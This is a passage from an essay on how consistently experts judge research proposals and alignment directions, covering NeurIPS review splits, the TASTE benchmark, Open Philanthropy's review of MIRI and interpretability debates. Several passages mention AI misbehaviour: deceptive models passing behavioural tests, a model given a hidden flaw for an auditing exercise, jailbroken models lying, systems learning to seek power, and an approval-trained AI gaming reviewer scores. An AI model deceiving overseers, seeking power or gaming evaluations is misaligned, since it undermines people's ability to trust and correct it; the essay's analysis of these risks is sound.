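Some disagreements do little harm, because when two proposals are about equally good, it hardly matters which one a team picks. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs of the 203 split papers what the other committee had written, and got feedback on 99 of the papers. In 48% of the responses, the area chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Treating borderline cases as agreements lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%, but it would also make random committees look more consistent.

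Other splits are more worrying because one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. The conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and the chairs rejected four papers because of such flaws. Four is a small share of 203, but the count can't include papers whose flaws both committees missed.

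Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, a task somewhat closer to looking for safety problems. They flagged 23 papers in one set of copies and 22 in the other, and three papers were flagged in both. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so clearer instructions might have helped.

Spending more time on a paper doesn't necessarily produce agreement. In a companion survey, co-authors who had spent months on several of the submitted papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed half the time, so their chance-corrected agreement was also about a third.

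### Reliability and validity

Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently judges reach the same verdict, but not validity, which is how closely the verdict tracks what they are supposed to judge. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their verdicts would be wrong. They could also finish in minutes, so they would score much better than the real reviewers on Leike's two measures, agreement and effort.

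Low reliability does limit validity. If the scores of two independent committees correlate at r, neither committee's scores can correlate with true quality above √r. In 2021 the committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, so the limit is about 0.77. Under the assumptions of the earlier best-of-n calculation, a correlation between score and quality (ρ) of at most 0.77 means that a committee like this would gain at most 1.9 standard deviations by choosing the best of 100 proposals. The real gain could be much lower, because any bias the committees share raises r without making their scores more accurate.

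Cortes and Lawrence tested the validity of the review scores by comparing them with citation counts seven years later. For the 414 papers presented in 2014, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). For the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at picking out the strong ones.

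That conclusion may be slightly too harsh on the reviewers. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also depend on popularity, and the score wasn't meant to predict them. But reviewers separately judged whether a paper might have a major impact, and those judgments correlated only somewhat better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. If so, an AI system trained for approval could improve its scores by writing more clearly without doing better research.

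They also argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, varied mistakes are better than consistent ones, which would always shut out the same kind of paper. This makes sense for a conference, because researchers can resubmit a good paper elsewhere. It is less reassuring when an AI system can submit a million proposals, because a bad proposal needs only one lucky review to be accepted.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

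Conference reviewers read finished papers with results. Leike's plan also needs people to judge proposals, and experts seem to agree less about those.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated other ideas, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from people. Writing an idea took an average of 5.5 hours and reviewing one took 32 minutes, about a tenth as long. Leike's figure for papers is a hundredth, which is lower because most of the work on a paper comes after the idea.

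Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% by chance, even though the review form defined every score in detail. The same measure gave 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for a set of ICLR 2024 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these figures are about 0.12 for the ideas, 0.32 for NeurIPS and 0.44 for ICLR.

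The gap probably exaggerates how much harder ideas are to judge. Each idea had only two to four reviewers, so half of the reviewers was often one person, while the NeurIPS figure compares whole committees. ICLR reviewers can also read one another's reviews before finalizing their scores, which makes them look more consistent. Still, 56% is very close to the 50% expected by chance, even though the first half of the reviewers had placed these ideas at opposite ends of the range.

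A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether experts would reach the same verdicts after the ideas were carried out. It randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on them and wrote short papers on the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores in the table are out of 10.

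| Source of the idea | Overall score as an idea | Overall score once carried out | Expected effectiveness as an idea | Effectiveness once carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (19 ideas) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI (24 ideas) | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher before researchers carried the ideas out. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower than the others, although with so few projects this difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell by more, and that difference is statistically significant. Within each group, an idea's score before the work was generally only weakly correlated with its score afterwards.

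Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers rated the code equally good for both kinds of idea and thought the projects followed the original proposals about equally closely. In six AI projects, the researchers had used a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges, but leaving those projects out didn't change the result.

Reviewers could see more in a finished paper than in an idea. They often scored ideas on the assumption that the method would work, and one called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". They rarely noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs or results that might not generalise until they had a paper to read. In the 2024 study, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with how exciting the idea seemed and only 0.10 with how feasible it was.

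For Leike's plan, the direction of the error matters more than its size. The reviewers as a group overrated the AI ideas, so more reviews of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the ranking. The evidence is limited because all the ideas were about prompting, the AI model is now old, and the later scores are also human opinions, though informed by experiments.

### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

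Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide the most direct evidence on alignment research in *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well AI models judge safety research proposals. The best model they tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. To build the benchmark, they first had to find out how well researchers agree with one another.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which funds four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to each proposal, and they added some of their own. Claude then wrote 80 proposals for each of the final 45 questions. AI graders and an AI agent, with some human feedback, narrowed each set of 80 to three, leaving 135 proposals in total.

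Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 short proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The four judges for each question then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for an hour per 15 proposals and revised their scores.

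Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't been part of the discussion. They left out ties, so chance agreement is 50%. The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it.

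Discussion alone didn't help, but it may have made strong confidence more informative. Averaging a confident researcher's original score with their partner's gave only 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than combine their initial views. Some disagreements had simple causes that a conversation can easily fix, such as one person misreading a proposal.

The 68% comes from 58 comparisons. Even if they were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. One researcher made 30 of the comparisons, and that person's agreement with the others rose only from 59% to 62%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 28 comparisons made by six other people.

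### How filtering produces 77%

Baig and colleagues wanted an answer key that other researchers would mostly accept, so they kept only some of the preferences:

- The researcher had strong confidence in their scores for both proposals after discussion.
- The researcher's overall scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five.
- No proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

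They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs.

That number comes from unusually easy comparisons. Four researchers each compared three pairs of proposals for each of 45 questions, making about 540 judgements. Only 19 of these met the first two conditions. On ordinary comparisons, agreement was still close to 50%.

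This is a sensible way to build a test, and it shows that researchers can sometimes tell when others are likely to share their preferences. A team that acted only on confident, clear-cut preferences would make fewer arbitrary choices, but it would leave most of the proposals unjudged. Many of the unfiltered proposals may also have been about equally good, since one model wrote them all and the same graders selected them. Leike's plan would have the same problem if AI judges did the early filtering and left people to choose among very similar finalists.

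The 77% matches Leike's figure for NeurIPS, but it represents more agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is 50% here, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.54, compared with 0.345 for NeurIPS. However, the NeurIPS committees had to decide on every paper that its authors didn't withdraw, including the hard ones.

The estimate is also rather indirect. In many pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues checked which proposal scored higher, often using different people's scores for the two. This gave a usable result for 85 of the 92 pairs. They think the method slightly underestimates agreement, because people use the 1–5 scale differently. Agreement was 83% when one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. They dropped some pairs to meet the limit of ten appearances, and dropping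 different ones gives estimates between 70% and 82%. They also tested their filtering conditions on the same data, so the estimate may be somewhat too high.

The answer key reflects the taste of only six researchers, two of whom supplied 65 of the 92 preferences. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. When four of them judged proposals for 24 further questions, generated in a slightly different way, agreement was much lower, and Baig and colleagues left those data out of the benchmark. In another exercise, with longer proposals and no discussion, agreement was around 50%.

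Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which were best. Baig and colleagues call the 77% an estimate of the researchers' accuracy, but it measures agreement. The reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues also judged untested ideas, and their preferences poorly predicted the results when somebody carried out those ideas.

One group of experts may not rank another group's favourite proposals highly, as a small trial shows. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a different AI system and entered their two favourites in the selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors, who didn't know that an AI had written them, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are too few to show how often this happens, but Baig and colleagues were experienced in this kind of work.

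All the TASTE proposals describe experiments that one or two people could finish in about four months. Agreement may well be lower for more theoretical work. In the essay where he cites the NeurIPS figures, Leike writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

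## Which alignment approaches researchers disagree about

Experts who judge individual proposals agree only slightly more often than chance, and a research direction is harder to judge than a proposal. Two researchers who disagree about a direction may be disputing whether its results are true or whether they matter. Someone can accept every theorem in a paper and still think the paper does nothing for safety. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked experts both questions and published much of their responses.

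### Mathematical theories of agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, concentrated from 2013 on agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that this research would make aligned systems easier to develop later.

One of MIRI's topics was logical uncertainty. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Standard probability theory gives "that digit is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. A reasoner without the time to compute it should presumably assign a probability of about 1/10, and MIRI wanted a general theory of how such a reasoner should assign probabilities.

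Another topic was how a system could trust a new version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A program that installs an update only after proving that the update reasons soundly may run into this limit, because the update reasons the same way the program does.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent a long time trying to understand why MIRI thought research on how AI systems should reason mattered so much. Dewey's *My current thoughts* (2017) gives the argument he found most convincing, which is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is powerful enough. On this argument, designers who have no satisfying account of how the system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic.

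Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought this was a decent summary but softened it in the comments. He didn't expect the code to be free of bugs, and he thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work or was obviously misaligned. He worried about early choices that look minor and are hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in C with a special character instead of storing the string's length. That decision was still causing security holes decades later.

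### How the 2016 review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to choose five especially noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. At the funder's request, MIRI leaned towards results from newer staff, to show what an additional hire might contribute. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty and one was about self-trust.

The funder's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the work, as did seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside. Two of the advisers read each of the four written papers. Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed the fifth result, because it was still confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss it.

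The outside reviewers' job was to judge the arguments, how new and difficult the results were, and what the results added to the theory of reasoning. The advisers had to say whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI.

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. According to the funder's summary, its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student might produce the total output in one to three years without supervision. The funder also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

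Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, and thought a case could be made for anything between zero and that amount. Its reasons for giving something included MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem and the time its staff had put into the review. It also doubted its own assessment, because so few people were clearly qualified to judge the research. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this might be because he understood it better.

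### Where the reviewers differed

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much judgements of a paper's quality can differ from judgements of its importance.

The paper on self-trust, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the most admired. It describes software in which a program can reason about programs that check proofs about further programs, down to any depth chosen in advance. Greater depth requires stronger assumptions about the existence of very large infinite sets. The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone.

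The two advisers were less interested. One rated the paper's promise for AI safety as "fairly typical" of the proposals they had seen. The other thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual". This adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and so thought a problem about systems that prove theorems would probably never come up.

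A second paper dealt with making predictions when the correct answers arrive after long delays. Its outside reviewers disagreed even about how hard the work was. One thought a junior professor or postdoc with the right background could get the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the results in a day or two.

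The first of these reviewers also found gaps in the main proof. Soares (2016) accepted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the proof was a bit lax. Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote clarifications of the disputed steps, which MIRI added to the paper. The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper already contained an example in which that method fails, and explained how to verify it. Both disputes were about whether a mathematical claim was true, and a competent mathematician could check either answer in an afternoon or so.

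In the disputes about importance, by contrast, Soares kept agreeing with the criticism. He accepted that the delayed-feedback algorithm was easy to come up with and added little to existing knowledge, and he endorsed nearly everything in the harsher of the two outside reviews.

Running time is the clearest example. A reviewer of the third paper, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, compared its algorithm with methods people could use and objected that it was useless in practice because it takes doubly exponential time. Soares didn't dispute the running time, but he compared the algorithm with the best existing theories of ideal reasoning, which describe something no computer could ever calculate. He therefore saw an algorithm that a computer could run in principle as progress.

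Soares traced most of the difference in priorities to two other questions. Compared with the advisers, he thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be much harder, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of powerful AI comes first. More reviews of the papers wouldn't have answered either question, because the papers don't contain the answers.

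### Predicting the verdict

Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down his predictions. For the paper on mathematical statements, he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer's verdict would be "meh", a 20% chance that it would be "good", and a 20% chance that it would be "bad". For the paper on self-trust, he gave a 10% chance of "good".

MIRI also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without a lot more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, lukewarm reviews are almost no evidence of the work's quality. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of good foundational work and 90% of bad foundational work, an unimpressed review would multiply the odds that the work is good by only 8/9. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and said it saw no compelling alternative way to address the question.

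The prediction is hard to evaluate, because researchers whose work was unimpressive would also have good reason to make it. The reviews give some reason to doubt it. The outside reviewer of the self-trust paper was impressed without any long discussion, which Soares had given a one in ten chance of happening. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one of them reported several. So the reviewers could recognise difficult work and find mistakes, but it is much less clear whether they could recognise important work.

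### What changed afterwards

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the main reason was one very positive review of a new result called logical induction. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work.

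Logical induction grew out of two of the papers from 2016. One gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that two statements that can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other gave a method for learning from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. The simple versions of the two methods seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Soares had said earlier that neither paper was especially compelling alone and that the interest lay in the relationship between them. The result is a point in his favour, since reviewers who read one paper at a time were badly placed to see that relationship.

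Open Philanthropy increased its funding even though its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. But it now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, so a bigger grant didn't require believing that the agenda would probably work. When Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 in 2019, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

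In his 2017 post, Dewey gave roughly a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems. Few AI researchers had become advocates of the work, which he took as further evidence against it. He concluded that a mature version had about a 20% chance of significantly helping if people did little other alignment research. He then halved this to 10% because he expected that training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval would solve most of the problem.

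He wasn't sure how much weight to put on the lack of advocates. MIRI's decision theory had also won over few professional philosophers, but he believed MIRI was right about it and blamed poor communication. Still, he knew a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously and rated it highly, and he knew of no similar support for the rest of the agenda. His estimate also stayed well above 1% because thoughtful people at MIRI disagreed with him. He wanted the research to continue at about its existing size, partly because hardly anybody else would fund it.

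One reader suspected that the rival to MIRI's approach, mostly Christiano's work, looked better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. The reader estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, down to actual code. He also expected many of their problems to appear in MIRI's approach once somebody worked out the details. Both points matter when comparing any new direction with an old one, since the old one will usually have more known faults.

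From 2017 to 2020, MIRI focused mainly on a separate, engineering-heavy programme, which Soares judged in 2020 to have "largely failed" (MIRI 2024). In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. By the end of 2024, it thought that alignment research had gone far too slowly and that, without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research, extinction was extremely likely (MIRI 2024).

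MIRI made this shift without conceding to the reviewers. It still thought that people lack the understanding they need and that most of the field was working on topics beside the core difficulties, but it had given up hope of getting that understanding in time. One staff member disagreed with the shift, arguing in a footnote to the update that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage. In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time".

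The advisers' forecast about deep learning has held up well so far. All of today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, and their developers don't rely on MIRI's formalisms to make them safe. This is fairly strong evidence about how useful the formalisms have been, but weaker evidence about whether people can safely build much more capable systems without such a theory, which was the question Soares cared about.

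People were still arguing about agent foundations in August 2026, in the comments on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective of the alignment field. Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, rates agent foundations highly. One reader couldn't see why, and thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin, but accepted that some fields do stay messy, and that it is hard to tell from the inside whether a subject is messy or just not yet understood. Another reader, who had come up with some of the early results in agent foundations, described it as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, without much connection to aligning the AI systems now in development.

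### Looking inside the model

Amodei and Olah, two of the sceptical funder's advisers in 2016, later helped found Anthropic. Olah leads its research on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Amodei, the chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay that this research was urgent. Developers train a model without designing what goes on inside it, so they often can't explain why it does something. Behavioural tests have limits too, because a deceptive model might pass them.

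Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several of the other teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools. He worried about timing because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

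Much of the optimism at the time was about sparse autoencoders. A model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Many of these items correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular city or a kind of programming error. Anthropic had found over 30 million dictionary items in one of its models.

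In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a test of ways to detect when a user had harmful intentions, including in prompts unlike the ones used to build the detector. A linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal numbers, was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors using around 20 items from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team lowered the priority of its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

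There was little argument about the measurements, but researchers disagreed about what followed from them. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied in a paper a few months later that sparse autoencoders are a poor tool for acting on known concepts but a good one for discovering unknown ones. This difference matters for Amodei's purpose, because someone auditing a model for hidden aims doesn't know in advance what to look for. But on the case that the team could score, sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method.

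The result is also only limited evidence about interpretability as a whole, because a linear probe uses the model's internals too, so one way of using them beat another.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued more broadly in May 2025 that interpretability won't reliably detect deceptive AI and that developers should use it as one safeguard among several. In December his team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest method first. Within days Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had run the 2022 experiments on over-optimising reward models, published a defence of the more ambitious goal. At the start of 2026, the leading teams agreed that models' internals contain useful information but disagreed about whether anyone should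 try to understand them completely.

Here, unlike in the MIRI case, evidence changed what people worked on. The DeepMind team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, but it tested them against a simple alternative, using a clear score, and acted on the result. There is no such test yet for the larger hope that people will one day understand a whole model.

### Fixing one model at a time

Most alignment work at AI companies is now empirical and incremental. Researchers find a failure in a current model, try to fix it, measure the result and move on to the next failure. Leike is optimistic about this approach. In a January 2026 post, he argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable, partly because developers keep getting better at correcting their models' behaviour.

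Evan Hubinger had published his more worried account the previous November. He leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find weaknesses in the company's alignment work, so he and Leike see much the same evidence. He doesn't dispute that it is encouraging. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he particularly praises the character of an older one, Claude 3 Opus. But he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. He expects more trouble from training on long real-world tasks, because a system that learns to pursue goals over months may learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them.

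The two men disagree about how much the good record predicts. Others accept the record and draw a conclusion between theirs. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. But it also argues that this improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability, so the danger can grow even as alignment improves. Resistance to deliberate attacks, for instance, remains unsolved.

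*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also from 2026, tries to estimate how much work remains by comparing the years of work alignment might take with those that went into other large problems. It concludes that alignment is harder than making steam engines safe and probably less hard than the Apollo programme. The writer has become less pessimistic over the past five years, mainly because language models have properties that make some earlier fears irrelevant. The writer's estimate, openly a guess, is that the work is 10–20% done and won't be finished in time at the present rate. The paper shows that someone can be encouraged by language models, as Leike is, and still be unwilling to let AI systems align themselves unsupervised.

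MIRI's position is further from both Leike's and Hubinger's. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think people shouldn't try to align superhuman AI at their present level of intelligence. They would rather wait until some form of cognitive enhancement has made people smarter. On this view, a series of successful fixes to current models is irrelevant.

### Research that might make things worse

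The disagreements so far have been about how much a direction helps, but Ngo argues that some directions have done harm. In another post in his series, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he says that a "pragmatic alignment" approach helped the three leading AI companies push hard towards human-level AI in the name of safety. He thinks that, as a result, the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes. The list includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, and he singles out efforts to build automated alignment researchers.

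If he is right, a method could work exactly as reported and still leave the world worse off. Nobody could settle this by replicating the experiments, because it depends on what would have happened if the researchers had done something else.

Readers of the retrospective pressed Ngo on that. One asked how fast capabilities would have advanced if nobody had tried to do alignment research in public. Another suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance, so the outcome doesn't show that anyone chose badly. A third said that many of the people Ngo wanted to convince are glad Anthropic exists, because they think it has done more alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place, and that it may support a pause.

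Ngo's own preference for research that produces deep new concepts is also open to objection, because a real advance in understanding intelligence might speed up capabilities more than anything the pragmatists have done. Ngo called this a deep gap in his argument that he would have to bridge. He had some intuitions about why conceptual work favours alignment over capabilities, but he hadn't yet explained them in a way that would persuade a sceptic.

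Wei Dai made a related complaint about MIRI, whose plan around 2013 was to have a small team build a self-improving AI. Dai thought that a funder who had given MIRI more money in 2016 would have been paying for an attempt at this. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan by then, and added that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and nobody got past it. Dai cited what a former employee had told him and the fact that MIRI hadn't clearly retracted the plan until much later. Ten years after Open Philanthropy's review, people who knew MIRI well disagreed about whether a larger grant would have been good for the world, and partly about what it would have paid for.

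### Asking researchers to rate directions

Case studies overrepresent people who argue in public. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. They rated each area's importance (how far solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (how much progress extra funding could bring within a couple of years). All but one named at least one area as both important and tractable. Research on detecting dangerous capabilities early ranked near the top.

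That is a more optimistic picture than the three disputes give, but the two are compatible, because specialists can each think some direction is worth pursuing while disagreeing about which one. An average rating can also hide a dispute. A direction that half of the raters score 5 out of 5 and the other half score 1 has the same average as a direction that everyone scores 3, and a panel might well have split this way on agent foundations.

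Each rating also depends on a small group, because there are 105 areas and 53 people, most of whom know only some of the areas well. The people who know an area best are often the ones who chose to work in it. Ngo relies on such people when he argues that solving agent foundations could produce a theory as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. He concedes that most people don't believe this, and he cites the leading researchers in agent foundations on the grounds that they can see most clearly what a path to such a theory would look like. They may be the best judges available, but they had already committed their careers to agent foundations.

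## Why the disagreements last and what they show

Researchers have argued about agent foundations for ten years, and it is hard to reconstruct where each argument stalled. Baig and colleagues have better records of much smaller disagreements, because they recorded hour-long discussions in which pairs of safety researchers compared their scores for AI-written proposals. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, then summarised 129 disagreements from the transcripts and assigned each one a main cause.

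| Main cause | Share | Can discussion remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Only with evidence that both accept |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Sometimes |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Usually |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Partly, since the author isn't there to ask |
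| Unclear how closely a proposal had to answer its question | 5% | Yes, by agreeing on a rule |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The causes of disagreement that a conversation can plausibly fix add up to 37%. The two largest causes overall add up to 44%, and either can leave two people disagreeing even when they understand each other perfectly.

One pair of researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces. The first researcher liked it as the simplest first step. The second thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research showing that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After the discussion, the first researcher gave the two proposals equal scores but still ranked the simple one first, and the second didn't change position. The case also shows that the percentages are rough,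 because each disagreement is assigned only one main cause. Here the pair weighed novelty differently, but the first researcher also hadn't seen any relevant papers.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers who weren't in the conversation, which may explain why conversation didn't raise agreement overall even if it can fix a third of disagreements. Clearing up a misreading raises this measure only if those other researchers read the proposal correctly and have similar expectations.

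Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies ask researchers to judge proposals only in their own narrow areas. Specialists would know the earlier work and would probably share more expectations, so they should agree more often, though they might not be right more often.

### Aumann's theorem

According to a famous argument, reasonable people shouldn't be able to disagree like this. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational people can't "agree to disagree". Suppose Ann and Ben start with the same prior probabilities, observe different things and update by Bayes' rule. If their resulting probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal.

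To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben, including that Ann's probability for the claim is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. Ann's probability would be q₁ after any private observation consistent with C. The probability of the claim given C alone is the average over those possible observations, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning about Ben gives q₂. Both are the probability of the same claim given C, calculated from the same prior, so they are equal.

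Other economists extended this result to many kinds of interaction. According to *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012), the literature gives the impression that Bayesians who interact keep disagreeing only in pathological models.

Alignment researchers don't meet the theorem's conditions. They make mistakes, as the 17% for misreading shows. They also seldom state probabilities, so a researcher who calls a direction "promising" may mean a 5% chance of success or a 60% chance. And the theorem is about beliefs, not priorities. Two people with identical beliefs can rank proposals differently if they want different things. (Some disagreements over weights are factual underneath, though. If both researchers only want to reduce risk, how much novelty should count depends on what kind of research reduces it.)

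The most important condition is the shared prior. Ann and Ben have to agree beforehand on how likely the claim is, and on how likely every possible observation would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

### The same five successes

Suppose Ann and Ben both think present alignment methods have a 10% chance of working on a much more capable model. Researchers then try the methods on current models, and the methods work five times in a row.

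Ann thinks each success is three times as likely if the methods will work on the stronger model as it is if they won't. Her odds start at 1 to 9, and five successes multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. That gives 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Ben thinks the methods would succeed on current models either way, so his probability stays at 10%.

Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They started with the same probability for the claim, they know the same results, and they can tell each other everything they think. Leike and Hubinger, who see much the same evidence at Anthropic, are a milder case.

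Someone who is open to both readings need not end up midway between Ann and Ben. Suppose Cara gives even odds to each reading. On Ann's, the methods succeed on a current model 90% of the time if they will work on the stronger one and 30% if they won't. On Ben's, they succeed 90% of the time regardless. After five successes, Cara gives the methods an 18% chance of working on the stronger model, and further successes will never raise that above 18.2%.

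This happens because the successes also count against Ann's reading. Cara starts out thinking that the methods probably won't work on the stronger model. If Ann's reading were right, she should therefore expect to see a lot of failures, and none arrive. Her confidence in Ann's reading falls from 50% to about 9%. In general, if she starts with probability p for the claim and r for Ann's reading, a long run of successes takes her towards

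p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

With p at 10%, she ends up above 50% only if r was above 89% to begin with.

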